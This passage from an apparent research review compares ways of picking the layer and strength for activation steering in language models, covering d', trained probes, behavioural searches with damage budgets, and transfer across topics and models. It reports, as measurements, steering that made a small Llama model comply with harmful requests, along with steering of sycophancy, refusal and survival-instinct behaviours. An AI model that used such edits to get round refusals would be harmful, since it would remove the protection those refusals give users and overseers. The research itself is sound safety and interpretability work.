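| Bourrel and colleagues | trained probe | fewer misheard words | correlations from −0.29 to 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | probe trained on sound or images, tested on text | joy in generated text | peaks at layers 27 and 20 |
| Billa | trained probe | probability of one token | 1%, 40% and 87% of the best effect |
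| Billa | model's output matrix | probability of one token | correlations from 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Hundia and colleagues | d' | multiple-choice answers that show a behaviour | median of 83% of the best gain |

d' can keep rising after accuracy has almost reached 100%. If the projections of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold along the steering vector has an accuracy of Φ(d'/2), which is 99.4% at a d' of 5 and almost exactly 100% at 10. The most separable behaviours in the study by Hundia and colleagues had peak d' values in this range. These two accuracies are hard to distinguish with a few hundred examples, even though d' is twice as high at one layer as at the other.

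When accuracy varies between layers, it can indicate how strongly steering will affect the model. In another of Billa's experiments, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a small Llama model was 65% accurate at the first layer and 100% accurate at layer 13. Across the eight layers where Billa tested steering, accuracy correlated at 0.945 with how much steering made the model comply with harmful requests.

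That accuracy and d' both describe the vector the researcher will add. A trained probe can be accurate because it uses some other direction, in which case its score is weak evidence about the edit.

The output matrix also provides information about g. Near the end of the network, few layers remain, so the effect of a push depends largely on which tokens the output matrix maps it to. The logit lens measures roughly this. Neither d' nor a trained probe contains any information about later layers, so they succeed at choosing a layer only to the extent that the network happens to use a concept where it is easiest to separate.

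The search by Hundia and colleagues may have made this easier. They left out the first ten layers, where earlier work had found that steering had little effect, so d' could not select an early layer that was readable but barely affected behaviour when edited. They also compared d' with the full search and not with a fixed layer, so some of the 83% may be only because most of the remaining layers were fairly good.

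### Choosing the layer and strength by behaviour

Measuring the output avoids these problems because the search optimises the effect the researcher wants. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tried layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32 on a validation set, for three models and a range of tasks about bias, morality and alignment. The best results usually came from around layer 14 of 32. The best strength was about 1, and a strength of 1 adds the difference of means without scaling it.

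For two tasks, however, the search chose much higher strengths, up to 32 for sycophancy and 8 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 21 and 13 percentage points respectively. When Cui and Chen limited the strength to 5, the average loss on the two tasks was 9 points. A validation score for the target behaviour alone does not measure this loss.

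Comparing layers also requires a common unit of strength. The typical length of a representation varies between layers, so the same α can make a relatively larger change at one layer than at another. Wang and colleagues always added a vector 12% as long as the representation it changed. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer, excluded any setting that produced too much garbled text, and compared the layers at their best remaining strengths.

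Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer*, set explicit limits on lost capability, much like the damage limits in the MANCE experiments but measured in the model's answers. The study covered seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each combination, the procedure was as follows:

1. Steer at every layer with strengths of +1 and −1, and find the layer where the results differ most.
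2. Try strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around it, and keep the layer with the largest total gain in the two directions.
3. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest gain among those that keep the loss on three general benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
4. Freeze the settings and test them on new questions.

The average behavioural gain was 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on test questions, and the validation and test gains had a rank correlation of 0.945. Choosing the best of many settings had therefore inflated the scores very little.

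The limits on damage held up less well. With a limit of 1 point, the procedure found an acceptable strength in 24 of 56 cases (each behaviour in each model, in both directions), but only nine of those strengths still improved the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of the 55 strengths found did so, and with 5 points, 43 of 56.

Some of the failures at the 1-point budget may come from the test itself. A setting passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget. If steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses, accuracy stays the same. But the standard error of the change is 0.8 points, so the lower end of the interval is more than 1 point below zero and the setting fails.

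Raj chose the layer before considering damage, so the procedure can miss a layer where steering is slightly weaker but much less harmful. The budget also limits damage only on the benchmarks it includes. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test used only 64 questions, and the loss was clearly different from zero in 14 of the 56 cases.

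Judging steered outputs from their representations would take less work than reading them. Hundia and colleagues tested this by running each output through the unsteered model and checking which side of the midpoint between the classes its representation fell on. This check almost always agreed with the multiple-choice answers for three of the five behaviours, but it was close to useless for sycophancy and survival instinct. In free text, it was unreliable for all five.

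### Whether the choices survive new prompts and models

The best depth for steering differs between models. In Raj's study, the behavioural search chose layers 11 to 16 of 32 in two Llama models and Mistral (0.35 to 0.52 on the scale from 0 to 1), but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 (0.63 to 0.70).

The best layer to edit also differs between tasks. In Billa's tests on Gemma, editing worked best on one-word answers at layers 22 to 24 of 26, a depth of about 0.9, and did not work at all in the middle layers. Those layers, and most of the ones Raj chose for Llama and Mistral, lie outside the band of 0.48 to 0.74 that Wang and colleagues describe as an invariant of these architectures. The band may suit emotions in the three models Wang and colleagues studied, but even there it covers about eight of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers.

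In Raj's tests, changing the topic weakened steering but usually did not reverse it. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa, with the layer and strength fixed. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a clear gain on the original topic, the median case kept 46.5% of that gain on the new one. Vectors meant to reduce or increase hallucination worked as intended in seven of eight cases when applied unchanged to TruthfulQA.

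Moving from multiple choice to free text caused more trouble. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering could reduce refusals but not increase them, and steering against hallucination slightly increased hallucination. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings. When Cui and Chen removed the answer options from ten bias tasks, steering still improved the answers on every task, although accuracy was lower than with the options.

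These tests measure how much of an effect remains at the chosen layer and strength, but not whether that layer is still the best one. When a sycophancy vector loses half its effect on political questions, the vector may be too specific to its original topic, or a different layer or strength may work better. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to repeat the search on the new prompts. If d' works as well on those prompts as it did for Hundia and colleagues, the search could be limited to the three layers with the highest d', which would take 15 runs instead of 110.
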